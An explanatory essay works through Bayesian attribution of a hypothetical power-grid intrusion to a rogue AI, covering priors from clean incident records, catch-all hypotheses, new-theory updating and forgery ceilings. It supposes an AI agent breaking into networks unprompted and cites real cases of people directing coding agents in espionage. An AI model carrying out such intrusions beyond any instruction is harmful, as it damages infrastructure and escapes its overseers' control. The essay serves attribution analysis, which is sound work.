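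Suppose that before opening the file, the analyst thinks there is a one-third chance that rogue AI actors are at large. If they are, she expects them to cause about 1% of intrusions, but she is very unsure of that figure, so she uses Beta(1, 99). Her prior probability that a rogue AI will cause the next intrusion is then 1/3 × 1%, or about 0.33%. The 100 incidents change both the one-third chance and the 1% estimate.

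She starts with how probable the clean record was. If no such actors are at large, it was certain. If they are and their share is s, it had a probability of (1 − s)^100. She doesn't know s, so she averages over the Beta(1, 99) distribution, whose density is 99(1 − s)^98:

P(no cases in 100 | at large) = ∫ 99(1 − s)^98 × (1 − s)^100 ds = 99/199 ≈ 0.497

The integral runs from 0 to 1. The clean record was therefore about half as probable if rogue AI actors are at large as it was if they aren't, which is a likelihood ratio of about 0.5. Her prior odds were 1 to 2, so:

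posterior odds = 0.5 × 0.497 ≈ 0.249
P(at large | no cases in 100) = 0.249 / 1.249 ≈ 20%

The share changes as well. After 100 clean incidents Beta(1, 99) becomes Beta(1, 199), and its mean falls from 1% to 1/200, or 0.5%. Multiplying the two layers gives the new prior:

20% × 0.5% = 0.1%

This is about a tenth of Laplace's figure for the same record. The original 1% share has fallen by half, and the chance that the actors are at large has fallen by two-fifths. A single confirmed case would immediately raise the first layer to nearly 100%.

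Both of her starting figures were invented, so it is worth checking how much they matter. If she had given a 10% chance to the actors being at large, the result would have been about 0.03%, and at 90% it would have been about 0.4%. The expected share has a less obvious effect:

| Expected share before the record, if at large | Chance they are at large, after 100 clean incidents | Expected share after | Resulting prior |
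|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 0.9% | 0.04% |
| 1% | 20% | 0.5% | 0.10% |
| 0.1% | 31% | 0.09% | 0.03% |

Assuming that rogue AI actors are ten times more active, or ten times less, lowers the prior. If they caused 10% of intrusions, the file would almost certainly contain some of their cases, so the absence of such cases is strong evidence that no rogue AI is at large. If they caused 0.1%, the file would be weak evidence about whether they exist, but they would hardly ever be the culprit. With a one-third chance that they exist and a share of intrusions distributed as Beta(1, b), no value of b raises the prior above about 0.1%. Analysts who disagree about how active rogue AI would be can therefore still agree on a ceiling, as long as they agree on the chance that it is at large.

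Laboratory tests could raise the probability in the first layer, but a long enough record without a case would lower the probabilities in both. After 1,000 incidents without a case, the two-layer prior would be about 0.004%, while Laplace's rule would still give 0.1%.

### How many of the 100 incidents count?

Every calculation so far has treated the file as 100 trials in which a rogue AI could have been the culprit and investigators would have noticed if it was. A real file would probably contain far fewer such trials.

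No AI system could have carried out an intrusion in 2012, so finding that a state was behind one that year is not evidence about how often rogue AI causes intrusions now. Davidson calls the point at which failures start to be informative the "regime start-time". For AGI he mostly uses 1956, when researchers founded the field at Dartmouth College. By 2020 there had been 64 years without success, so Laplace's rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about 20% by 2036. Starting in 2000 instead, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, raises the chance by 2036 to 43%.

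Davidson does not trust either figure, because Laplace's rule implies that researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. The rule also gives different answers for the same facts about AGI, depending on what counts as a trial. The chance of success in the first ten years drops to 83% if a trial lasts two years and rises to 99% if it lasts a month.

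To remedy this, he uses reference classes, such as how long ambitious research programmes usually take, to choose the probability of success on the first trial. The result, which he calls a semi-informative prior, has four inputs: the first-trial probability, the number of virtual successes, the start date and the definition of a trial. The analyst's Beta(1, 99) is a prior of this kind, with a first-trial probability of 1 in 100 and 1 virtual success.

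Davidson's central choice for the first-trial probability is 1 in 300, which gives a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036 if he starts counting trials in 1956 and 4.8% if he starts in 2000. The start date matters less when the first-trial probability is lower, because he learns little from failures he expected anyway. But if he starts in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, the chance falls to 0.22%. He thinks this gives ancient years far too much weight, because technology advanced so slowly then. If he weights each year by the progress made in it, the years before 1956 amount to only 139 to 220 trials, depending on the measure of progress, and the chance rises to about 3%.

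The definition of a trial matters more. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 goes from 4% when a trial is a calendar year to 8% when it is a 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers, and to 15% when it is a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system. Research and computing were growing fast, so the last two definitions put a large share of all trials between 2021 and 2036. These forecasts date from 2021 and use no evidence about how close researchers were to AGI, but they show the analyst how much estimates can differ when the record is the same.

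She could face an even larger gap. Suppose AI agents have been able to break into networks for ten years and no rogue case has occurred. If she counts years, Laplace's rule gives a 1/12 chance, about 8%, of a first case in the coming year. But if the amount of work agents do doubles every year, the coming year will contain about as much work as all earlier years combined. If she counts work instead of years, the same rule gives a chance of about 50%, however long the clean record is.

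A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a summary of Davidson's model, denied that a "first trial" was clear-cut and called the approach useless. The complaint has some force for AGI, since nobody can point to a separate attempt that failed. An intrusion is a distinct event with a date and usually a victim, so the grid analyst can define a trial more easily, but she has difficulty deciding which of her incidents qualify.

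Some of them may also have the wrong cause written next to them. If a rogue AI broke in with tools that a state's hackers commonly use, investigators may well have blamed the state. Suppose they would recognise only half of the intrusions that rogue AI causes. The chance that any one incident produces a recognised case is then s/2, and the chance of a file with no recognised cases is:

(1 − s/2)^100 ≈ (1 − s)^50

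The approximation holds when s is small. The 100 incidents therefore carry about as much information as 50 in which investigators would have recognised every case. If investigators would recognise only one case in ten, the 100 incidents are equivalent to about 10, and if they would recognise none, the incidents provide no information.

The count shrinks further when incidents share a culprit. If one criminal group broke into 20 grid operators in a single campaign, those 20 intrusions are closer to one trial than to 20, because a single decision led to all of them.

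The table shows the effect of these corrections. The middle column assumes that investigators would recognise half of all rogue AI cases. The last column also assumes that only 40 of the intrusions happened after capable agents appeared, which leaves the equivalent of 20 intrusions with perfect recognition.

| Method | 100 incidents | Equivalent of 50 | Equivalent of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 1.0% | 1.9% | 4.5% |
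| Jeffreys' prior | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| 95% upper bound | 3% | 6% | 14% |
| Two-layer prior | 0.10% | 0.17% | 0.24% |

The corrections roughly quadruple the first three figures. With so few real incidents, the imaginary ones that the Laplace and Jeffreys methods add have a large influence, so an analyst using either method would mostly be reporting an assumption she never believed. Winkler and colleagues found the same problem with 20 observations, where the 95% limit ranged from almost zero to 13% depending on which supposedly neutral prior they chose.

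The estimate from the two-layer prior changes less because it started from figures the analyst was prepared to defend. It falls only from 0.33% to 0.24%, so she has learned very little from the record. Anyone who disputes her result would do better to question the one-third chance that rogue AI actors are at large, or the 1% share, than to re-examine the old intrusions.

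## What about explanations that nobody has listed?

The analyst can now defend a prior for rogue AI because she thought to put it on her list. Her "something else" line also covers culprits that nobody has thought of, and she can't leave them out of the calculation. With several explanations on the list, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of any one of them, Hᵢ, as:

P(Hᵢ | E) = P(Hᵢ) × P(E | Hᵢ) / [P(H₁) × P(E | H₁) + … + P(Hₖ) × P(E | Hₖ)]

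The sum in the denominator must include every way the evidence could have arisen. If the analyst leaves one out, the sum is too small and the listed explanations get too much probability.

Wesley Salmon's *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes* illustrates the problem with a nineteenth-century debate among physicists over whether light was made of particles or waves. Nobody could be sure that either theory was true. The philosopher Abner Shimony completed such lists with what he called the catch-all hypothesis, which here says that both theories are false. The analyst's "something else" is also a catch-all hypothesis.

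Shimony thought that scientists should give the catch-all a fairly high prior, because they have often had to choose among theories before anyone had conceived the right one. According to Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New theory about old evidence*, he also suggested not putting a number on it. The analyst's 5% is a judgement. It is low by Shimony's standard but defensible for break-ins, because most turn out to be the work of familiar kinds of culprit.

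### How probable is the evidence under "something else"?

In a discussion published in 1962 and reprinted in Barnard's *The “catch-all” factor*, the statistician George Barnard told his American colleague Leonard Savage that nobody could list all the hypotheses. Savage agreed that our lists are often incomplete, but said we can always complete them by adding "something else". He thought this would work as long as we could honestly call "something else" rather improbable.

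Barnard replied by asking for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else", which nobody can state. A hypothesis is useful in Bayes' theorem only if it assigns a probability to the evidence, and "none of the above" doesn't. Savage had already conceded that the probability of the evidence given "something else" was likely to be "particularly vague".

The vagueness matters a great deal in the grid case. Take the earlier finding that the intruder spent most of its time searching for a worthless file. The analyst put the chance of this at 1 in 1,000 if the rival state was responsible and 1 in 10,000 if it was a criminal group, or an accident or insider. This time she keeps her 5% for "something else" and tries several guesses for how probable the search would be under it:

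| Chance of the search under "something else" | "Something else" afterwards | Rival state afterwards | Rival state against criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 94% | 24 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7% | 88% | 24 to 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 44% | 53% | 24 to 1 |
| 1 in 2 | 98% | 2% | 24 to 1 |

The rival state is either almost certainly guilty or almost certainly innocent, depending on a number she cannot estimate. In principle, the number is the average probability of the search under the explanations in the catch-all, weighted by how probable each explanation is. Some of them would make the search certain, but that doesn't help unless she knows how probable those explanations are. Salmon calls the number utterly intractable, because a scientist could estimate it only by guessing the future history of science.

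She can sometimes set a useful limit on the probability of "something else". Suppose the intruders had left a ransom demand instead. She thought a criminal group would do this half the time and anyone else on her list 5% of the time. Even if "something else" were certain to produce a ransom demand, its probability would rise only to 24%, and the criminal group would still be at about 60%. "Something else" can't gain much when a listed explanation predicts the evidence well. If every listed explanation predicts it badly, the limit may be too high to be useful.

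### Comparing only the named suspects

The last column of the table doesn't change, and Salmon builds his answer on that fact. Divide Bayes' theorem for one named hypothesis by the same theorem for another, and the sum on the bottom cancels:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

This comparison no longer includes the catch-all, so the analyst can say that the rival state is 24 times as probable as a criminal group without having any opinion about culprits she hasn't imagined.

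Salmon was interested in how scientists choose between theories, and a comparison may be enough for that. He accepts that it doesn't show how good either theory is on its own. If a list leaves out the true explanation, the best one on it can beat the others by a huge margin and still be wrong. A government deciding whether to retaliate needs to know whether the probability that the rival state was responsible is 94% or 2%.

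Dennis Lindley, who also took part in the 1962 discussion, saw less of a problem. He said that all probabilities are conditional, and that these ones assume the answer is on the list. If somebody thought of a brilliant new hypothesis tomorrow, he would add it. Someone objected that its prior would then have changed from zero overnight, and Lindley replied that he had kept back a small amount, ε, for other hypotheses. Barnard pointed out that ε could be anything up to 1 and that "choice of letter has an emotional significance". The statistician Egon Pearson suggested that people know at the start that their probabilities are conditional, but "when you come to the answer you forget about it".

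Pearson's remark describes a real danger. An analyst might write "94%, assuming that the culprit is on our list", and someone may drop the assumption before the figure reaches a minister.

She might also try to keep a named suspect plausible by adding to its story. Salmon describes how supporters of the wave theory of light explained how waves could cross empty space by supposing that an invisible substance, the ether, filled it. The analyst could similarly suppose that the rival state searched for the worthless file as a decoy. The search would then be certain, but she would have to ask how often the state uses such a decoy. If it does so once in 1,000 intrusions, the decoy story has a prior of 60% × 1/1,000, and this lower prior exactly offsets the better fit.

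### What happens when somebody names a new suspect?

Bayes' theorem is a rule for updating on new evidence, but it doesn't cover what to do when someone thinks of a new hypothesis. Philosophers call this the problem of new theories. Wenmackers and Romeijn propose a rule for it, called open-minded Bayesianism, and illustrate it with the example of a food inspector.

The inspector wants to know whether a restaurant takes the required precautions against salmonella. If it does, each dish has a 1% chance of infection, and if it doesn't, the chance is 20%. She thinks both possibilities are equally likely, orders five dishes and tests them with strips that she assumes are perfect. All five test positive. The chance of that is 1 in 10 billion if the restaurant takes the precautions and about 1 in 3,000 if it doesn't, so it is now more than three million times as likely that the restaurant doesn't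 take them as that it does.

On a list of two, that looks like certainty. But five positives would be surprising even in a careless kitchen, where one positive or none is the usual result. The inspector begins to wonder whether her strips are contaminated and would turn positive whatever she tested. If her original list had only two lines, contamination had a prior of zero, and the five positives can't help it. Wenmackers and Romeijn's method avoids this as follows:

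1. The inspector starts with a catch-all as well as the two named hypotheses. She gives it a prior above zero but doesn't say how large, so her other probabilities hold only on the assumption that one of the named hypotheses is true.
2. She tests the dishes and uses Bayes' theorem to compare the two named hypotheses.
3. When she thinks of contaminated strips, she takes that hypothesis out of the catch-all, which shrinks but doesn't disappear.
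4. She gives the new hypothesis the prior it should have had before she tested anything.
5. She works out how probable the five positives were under it. They were certain.
6. She recalculates the probabilities of all three named hypotheses and leaves the ratio between the original two alone.

If the three explanations had equal priors, contamination is now 1/0.00032, or 3,125, times as probable as a careless kitchen. The inspector has reversed her conclusion without ordering any more dishes, because she now has a new explanation to compare with the others.

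The result depends heavily on the prior in the fourth step, which is easy to get wrong. The inspector thought of contamination because of the five positives, so she may be tempted to count them twice, first by giving contamination a high prior and then by raising its probability again because it predicts them perfectly. Wenmackers and Romeijn allow her to base the prior on base rates instead. If only 1 batch of strips in 10,000 is contaminated, a careless kitchen remains the more probable explanation, by about 1.6 to 1.

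The philosopher John Earman worried that each new theory would have to take its prior from an ever-smaller catch-all, leaving later theories little chance. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by never giving the catch-all a number, so it can't run out. They openly accept that this makes all their results conditional on the list, as Salmon's are.

### Splitting the 5%

The grid analyst did give her catch-all a number, which makes the bookkeeping simple. She takes the 0.1% prior for rogue AI that she got from a clean record of 100 incidents, and subtracts it from "something else":

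| Explanation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rival state | 60% | 60% |
| Criminal group | 25% | 25% |
| Accident or insider | 10% | 10% |
| Rogue AI actor | not named | 0.1% |
| Something else | 5% | 4.9% |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* describes the same operation in medicine. When doctors discover a disease, they "peel" it off the catch-all hypothesis that some unknown disease is causing a patient's symptoms, and the catch-all's prior falls by exactly the new disease's prior.

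Moving 0.1% from the unlisted explanations to rogue AI changes the analyst's result considerably, because she judged earlier that a rogue AI would search for a worthless file like this half the time. Leaving aside the 4.9% still assigned to unlisted explanations, the rival state's probability after the search is now 53%, and rogue AI's is 44%. Before she named rogue AI, the same calculation gave the rival state 94%.

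Naming rogue AI also helps her estimate the chance of the search under "something else" as a whole. Rogue AI makes up one-fiftieth of the original 5%, and the search would have a 1 in 2 chance if a rogue AI were responsible, so the overall chance must have been at least 1 in 100. That rules out the top two rows of the earlier table. She still doesn't know how likely the search would be under the other 4.9%, but each suspect she names and assesses narrows the range for the whole.

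Many economists and philosophers follow a similar rule even when there is no catch-all to draw on. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed it in 2013, and Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, state it for any two incompatible basic possibilities, A and B, that a person already had in mind:

P_new(A) / P_new(B) = P_old(A) / P_old(B)

Under Karni and Vierø's rule, which they called reverse Bayesianism, adding a new possibility leaves the ratios among the existing probabilities unchanged. Ordinary updating also keeps the ratios among the possibilities that remain, but it removes possibilities instead of adding them. If the analyst had started with 63%, 26% and 11% and no catch-all, giving rogue AI 1% would shrink each of those figures by one-hundredth of its value.

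The rule doesn't provide the 1%, so an analyst who follows it still has to find a prior for the newcomer by some other method. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) note in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* that the rule doesn't fully determine the new probabilities, and they add an assumption to narrow the possibilities.

Philosophers distinguish between expanding a list of explanations to include one that falls outside it and refining an existing entry. In *The Problem of New Theories*, Aronowitz points out that a catch-all entry for "something else" turns every expansion into a refinement, because nothing falls outside it. She also calls the catch-all somewhat ad hoc and, in many cases, psychologically inaccurate, since people who have a new idea often hadn't set aside any probability for it.

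### When the old ratios should change

Keeping the ratios is a sensible default, but it can give absurd results. Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, imagines that you are staying in a flat with Bob, who is a tenant, and his landlord. You hear someone singing in the shower. You give the landlord 50% and Bob 50%, so you also give 50% to "a tenant is singing". Then you realize there might be another tenant.

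"Bob" and "a tenant" had equal probabilities, so under the rule they must stay equal. But the other tenant is also a tenant, so the two can stay equal only if you give this new suspect zero probability of being the singer.

Steele and Stefánsson limit the rule to pairs of possibilities where the new idea doesn't favour one over the other. This gives a reasonable answer here. The landlord and Bob remain equally probable, but each becomes less probable than before, so all three people might end up with a probability of a third. The probability that a tenant is singing would then rise from a half to two-thirds.

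Mahtani replies with a second example. You are about to see a fair coin tossed, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Then you learn that some coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads should obviously stay at 50%, so the probability you give to Stonehenge should come only from the lion. This case has the same form as the flat, with heads in place of the landlord, the lion in place of Bob and tails in place of "a tenant". Yet in the flat, the new possibility should take probability from both old suspects. Mahtani concludes that no plausible restriction will make the rule work, and that the right answer depends on attitudes you already had, without noticing, towards things you hadn't thought of.

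Some defenders reply that "a tenant is singing" no longer means the same thing once you realise there may be two tenants, so the rule doesn't apply. Mahtani warns that if every new idea changes the meaning of the old ones, the rule never applies to anything. Others add the new tenant with a probability of zero, then raise that probability in a separate step. This conflicts with Cromwell's rule, because under Bayes' theorem no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

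Roussos's *Awareness revision and belief extension* (2024) offers a more promising reply. He separates working out the new set of possibilities from assigning probabilities to them, and argues that Mahtani's cases belong to the first stage. In the flat example, you would first settle how "a tenant" relates to Bob and the newcomer, then ask which probability ratios to keep. De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* defends the orthodox theory, including catch-alls, and describes becoming aware of something as learning to make finer distinctions.

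The power grid is a less artificial example. The analyst took her 60% for the rival state from 20 earlier intrusions, of which investigators had blamed 12 on that state. Suppose they had blamed 5 of the others on criminal groups, 2 on accidents or insiders and 1 on somebody else. After adding rogue AI to her list, she rereads the file and finds that investigators blamed the state for 3 of the 12 only because the intruder had stolen nothing and asked for no money, which seemed at the time to rule out everyone else. A rogue AI might do the same, so she stops counting those three cases toward any explanation.

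The rival state now has 9 of 17 cases (53%) and criminal groups have 5 (29%), so the state is 1.8 times as probable as a criminal group, down from 2.4 times. Considering the new suspect changed this ratio because it weakened the reasoning behind one of the two figures. This is true whether or not she gives rogue AI more than 0.1%.

A defender of fixed ratios could say that the analyst first named a suspect and then re-examined her evidence, and that the rule covers only the first step. That seems right, but it makes the rule much less useful, because anyone who applied it and stopped there would have kept a figure she no longer had good reason to believe. She should keep the old ratios only after checking whether the new suspect could have left the evidence they were based on.

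Ratios can also shift when the analyst isn't sure of her prior. In Schipper (2025), a person weighs several priors and uses the one she trusts most. Each prior keeps its own ratios when a new possibility appears, but a different prior may become the most trusted. The grid analyst had two reference classes, which put the rival state at 60% and 15%, so switching between them would change her figures a lot.

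There is no agreed general rule. Aronowitz objects that Steele and Stefánsson's approach, which lets any ratio change, is so flexible that it is hard to prove wrong. Pettigrew wrote in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* (2022) that philosophers still had no satisfactory account.

### How intelligence analysts handle the missing explanation

Intelligence agencies have long taught a method for weighing rival explanations called the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. Richards Heuer, a veteran of the US Central Intelligence Agency, set it out in his 1999 book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. The analyst draws a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. She then tries to rule hypotheses out, and ranks highest the one with the least evidence against it, even if another has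 more evidence for it.

Heuer dealt with unlisted explanations mainly by trying to make the list longer. He advised analysts to brainstorm at the start with colleagues who see things differently, and to reconsider the hypotheses once the table is filled in. He also warned them not to drop an explanation, such as deception by an adversary, merely because they had found no evidence for it. That advice would help keep rogue AI on the list.

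The method has no good way to score a catch-all explanation, though. "Something else" is consistent with any evidence, so if it had its own column, it would never have a mark against it and would always win. Without that column, the table only compares the listed explanations, as Salmon's ratios do, and the least bad of them can look correct.

If an important row of evidence fits none of the columns, the analyst has a warning that the list may be missing an explanation. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest that people typically look for a new theory when the evidence was very improbable under every hypothesis they had. They add that other, more probable results must have been possible. Without that condition, the analyst would always have a reason to look for a new theory, because the exact second at which an intruder logged in is improbable whoever did it. The search for the worthless file meets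 the condition, because any of the listed culprits would more probably have gone after something valuable.

Making the list longer can inflate the probability of the explanations on it. People tend to give an explanation more probability when it is split into parts, which psychologists call the unpacking effect. An analyst who takes four or five new suspects out of "something else" may give them more in total than the 5% she started with, so she should check the sum.

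To test whether Heuer's method helps analysts notice a missing culprit, researchers would have to leave the right answer off the list they give them. If the answer is always on the list, analysts can do well without suspecting that something is missing.

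## How strong must evidence be to overturn a familiar explanation?

The analyst now lists rogue AI separately, with a prior of 0.1%, so she can work out in advance how much evidence would change her mind. Her prior is equivalent to odds of 1 to 999, so she needs a likelihood ratio of 999 to reach even odds. To be 95% sure, which means odds of 19 to 1, she needs a likelihood ratio of 19 × 999, or about 19,000.

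| Prior for rogue AI | Ratio needed to reach 10% | Ratio needed to reach 50% | Ratio needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 99 | 1,881 |
| 0.1% | 111 | 999 | 18,981 |
| 0.01% | 1,111 | 9,999 | 189,981 |

The table includes a 10% column because a government may have reason to hold back from a strike long before rogue AI becomes the most probable explanation. The evidence can come from several clues combined. Three independent clues, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, give a combined ratio of 1,000, which is enough to raise the 0.1% prior to even odds.

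The table can also be used in reverse, to work out a prior from the evidence that would change someone's mind. I. J. Good suggested measuring strength of belief this way in 1950, and the physicist E. T. Jaynes took up the idea in *Queer uses for probability theory* (2012), the online edition of a chapter from his book *Probability Theory*. Suppose somebody claims to read minds, and you would reach even odds only after ten correct guesses, each with a 1 in 10 chance of being right by luck. Your prior for mind-reading is then about 1 in 10 billion, which is the figure Jaynes gives for himself. The grid analyst can check her 0.1% prior in the same way. If a single clue with a ratio of 50 would bring her to even odds, her real prior is closer to 2%.

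### Hume, Price and extraordinary claims

The saying "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" roughly summarizes the table. The astronomer Carl Sagan made it famous in his 1980 television series *Cosmos*, but the idea goes back at least to the philosopher David Hume. In "Of Miracles" (1748), Hume argued that testimony loses force the more unusual the event it reports. He defined a miracle as a violation of a law of nature, so all past experience counts against a witness who reports one. He concluded that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be more miraculous for the testimony to be false.

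Hume accepted that a sensible person would sometimes reject the truth on these grounds. His example was an Indian prince who had never seen frost and who, Hume thought, reasoned correctly when he refused to believe the first reports of it.

Richard Price, the Welsh minister and mathematician who prepared Thomas Bayes's essay on probability for publication, replied to Hume in 1767. In *Four Dissertations*, Price pointed out that people constantly accept ordinary testimony for very improbable events. The odds against any particular lottery result are enormous before the draw, yet we believe it when a newspaper reports it.

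The newspaper is so persuasive because it would very rarely print this particular number by mistake. Suppose there are a million tickets and the paper prints the wrong number 1% of the time, with each wrong number equally likely. It reports that ticket 472,913 won. If that ticket did win, the chance of this report was 99%. If another ticket won, the paper had to make a mistake and print 472,913 out of the 999,999 possible wrong numbers, a chance of about 1 in 100 million. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 99 million, which turns odds of 999,999 to 1 against the ticket into odds of 99 to 1 in its favour.

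Now suppose that 472,913 is the editor's own ticket, and that whenever the paper prints a wrong number, it is because he has substituted his own. The paper makes as many mistakes as before, but they all now produce the same report. If another ticket won, the chance of this report is therefore the full 1%. The likelihood ratio falls to about 100, and the probability that the editor really won is only about 1 in 10,000.

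Price was right that a tiny prior is no reason to dismiss a report. Evidence can also be extremely strong while looking ordinary, as a line of lottery results does. Hume's test still holds as arithmetic. A trace makes rogue AI more probable than not only if a rogue AI leaving that kind of trace is more likely than something else leaving it. Hume's treatment of past experience holds up less well. An unbroken record amounts to a prior of zero if it is supposed to rule an event out completely. Otherwise, it gives a small positive probability, like the analyst's 0.1%.

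In the grid case, a log entry with an exact time, address and command resembles an ordinary lottery number, because an error could have produced countless other entries. The claim "an AI did this and nobody told it to" is more like the editor's ticket, because it is dramatic and some people have a reason to choose it over other false stories. They include an employee who left a password on a public website and a state that wants to avoid retaliation.

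### Astonishing data and the third explanation

Jaynes gives an extreme example of this in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of the same chapter. In 1954, the psychical researchers Soal and Bateman reported an experiment in which Gloria Stewart tried to identify 37,100 cards by telepathy. By luck alone, she would be expected to get 7,420 right (20%), with a standard deviation of 77. They reported that she got 9,410 right (25.4%), which is 25.8 standard deviations above the number expected by luck.

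Jaynes compares pure luck with the hypothesis that telepathy gave Stewart exactly that success rate. The data favour telepathy by a ratio of more than 10¹³⁶. Even with his prior of 1 in 10 billion, the probability of telepathy would be a decimal beginning with more than 100 nines, but Jaynes still didn't believe she was telepathic.

The calculation goes wrong because it includes only two explanations, luck and telepathy. Jaynes lists other ways the report could have come about. The records could contain mistakes, or the experimenters could have overlooked a small mirror, left out Stewart's bad days, or faked the whole experiment. He calls all of these "deception", whether or not anyone meant to deceive, and thinks there may be a hundred such mechanisms plausible enough to consider. Any of them could have produced the reported scores about as easily as real telepathy.

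Luck then drops out, because it makes the data so improbable, and the contest is between telepathy and deception. If both fit the data equally well, only their priors matter:

P(telepathy | report) ≈ P(telepathy) / [P(telepathy) + P(deception)]

With Jaynes's prior of 1 in 10 billion for telepathy and, say, 1 in 1,000 for deception, the probability of telepathy after the report is about 1 in 10 million. That is a thousand times higher than before, but the probability of deception has risen from 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. A longer run of equally impressive scores wouldn't favor telepathy over deception, because deception would produce those scores too. According to Jaynes, later investigators found further evidence of deception in Soal's experiments.

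Laplace had noticed the same effect. Jaynes cites his remark that people who report miracles weaken the belief they hope to inspire, because their stories make it very probable that they are mistaken or lying.

The reasoning is sound, but it can lead people to reject a true report. Jaynes recalls that educated people in Laplace's youth dismissed the idea that stones fall from the sky. They changed their minds after a fall at L'Aigle in France in 1803 left fragments that Jean-Baptiste Biot and other scientists could study. Jaynes met similar disbelief when he and a student, G. L. Bretthorst, announced a method of analysing signals with a resolution orders of magnitude better than the standard method's. He thinks people would have believed a 50% improvement at once, but at first they thought it more probable that the two were charlatans. The doubters accepted the method after Jaynes and Bretthorst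 gave away the software, so that anyone could try it on data they chose.

The stones and the software both made deception less probable in a way that more reports of the same kind could not have. If a company announces that a rogue AI attacked the grid, it could provide much stronger evidence by releasing the raw logs to investigators with no stake in the answer than by making another announcement.

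### What does proof of AI involvement add?

In the grid case, the most important third explanation is a human-directed AI attack. Suppose that one grid intrusion in ten is of this kind. The analyst already counts these attacks in her lines for the rival state and criminal groups, so she now moves them into a group of their own. Her three groups are then a rogue AI at 0.1%, human-directed AI at 10% and everything else at 89.9%.

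Investigators then prove that an AI agent carried out the intrusion. For simplicity, suppose that nothing in the third group involves an AI agent, so the proof eliminates it:

P(rogue AI | an AI agent did it) = 0.1% / (0.1% + 10%) ≈ 1%

The proof was certain to turn up under either AI explanation, so it doesn't change the odds between them, which stay at 1 to 100. Rogue AI is now ten times as probable as before, but there is still a 99% chance that somebody ordered the attack. A headline such as "AI broke into power grid" would be true, but it would probably lead most readers to think that nobody ordered it.

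The result depends on how often people use AI agents for such attacks:

| Share of intrusions that are human-directed AI attacks | Probability of rogue AI once investigators prove that an AI agent did it |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.2% |

As more criminals and states adopt AI agents, signs of AI become weaker evidence of a rogue AI, unless rogue cases become more common at the same rate. Chocron and colleagues mention two cases in which people have already used agents this way. A suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code for espionage against about thirty targets, and a lone operator combined Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies.

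Nobody seems to have a good figure for the share of cyberattacks that involve AI. A cybersecurity professional told Bollinger and colleagues that the teams who defend company networks don't record whether an attack involved AI, because it makes no difference to stopping the intruder. He also expected it to become normal for cyber operations to combine human and AI work. If he is right, proof that AI was involved will soon be very weak evidence about whether a person ordered the attack.

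### The ceiling set by error and deception

Suppose the investigators find stronger evidence: a file on one of the grid's servers that appears to be the agent's own record of its reasoning, including a statement that nobody asked for the attack. The analyst assumes, in favor of the rogue AI explanation, that a rogue AI would certainly leave such a file. She then asks how often she would see one if the culprit was something else. The file could be fake, the investigators could have misread it, or an agent working for a criminal could have lost track of its instructions.

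If the answer is 1% of the time, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 divided by 0.01, or 100. Her odds of 1 to 999 become at most 100 to 999, which is a probability of about 9%. Writing ε for the chance of seeing the trace when no rogue AI was responsible, the general limit is:

maximum posterior odds = prior odds / ε

| Chance of the same trace without a rogue AI | Highest possible ratio | Highest possible probability, from a 0.1% prior |
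|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1% |
| 1% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 91% |

A longer or more detailed confession can be stronger evidence only if it would be harder to fake or misread. The analyst would do better to look for a second copy of the record on a system that the intruder couldn't reach and so couldn't have altered.

For a single trace to make her 95% sure, she would have to know that ε was below about 1 in 19,000. Investigators would probably be unable to measure a rate that low. By the rule of three, to show with 95% confidence that ε was below 1 in 19,000, they would need to examine about 57,000 intrusions with other known causes and find no such trace in any of them. Even showing that ε was below 1 in 999 would take about 3,000 such intrusions. No record supports an estimate of one in a million for the chance of a forgery.

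Past cases might also understate the chance of a forgery during a standoff. A rival state that expects retaliation has a reason to make its attack look like the work of an AI that nobody controls, and a stronger one as governments come to believe such explanations. The analyst's 1% might be fair for intrusions in general but far too low for this one. Raising ε to 10% lowers the ceiling to 1%.

Commercial motives can also produce false signs of AI autonomy. A practitioner told Bollinger and colleagues that dramatic stories of AI systems going rogue may reflect marketing and investor relations as much as what happened. The example was a social network advertised as a place for AI agents to talk to one another, where later analysis suggested that people ran or directed a significant share of the accounts. Bollinger and colleagues recommend treating AI companies as interested parties, including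 when they publish safety findings. But companies may also have reasons to play down an incident.

### Clues with a common source

Several independent clues can get past the ceiling on any one of them, because their likelihood ratios multiply. Clues that depend on each other can't be combined in this way. For two pieces of evidence, the correct rule is:

ratio for both = ratio for the first × ratio for the second, given the first

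Suppose the investigators find that the intruder typed commands faster than any human could, worked for 56 hours without a break and left comments in the style of a language model. Each clue on its own has a likelihood ratio of about 10 in favour of rogue AI, because it would appear in an intrusion by a rogue AI and otherwise only in human-directed AI attacks, which make up one intrusion in ten. Multiplying the three ratios gives 1,000, which raises the probability of rogue AI from 0.1% to 50%.

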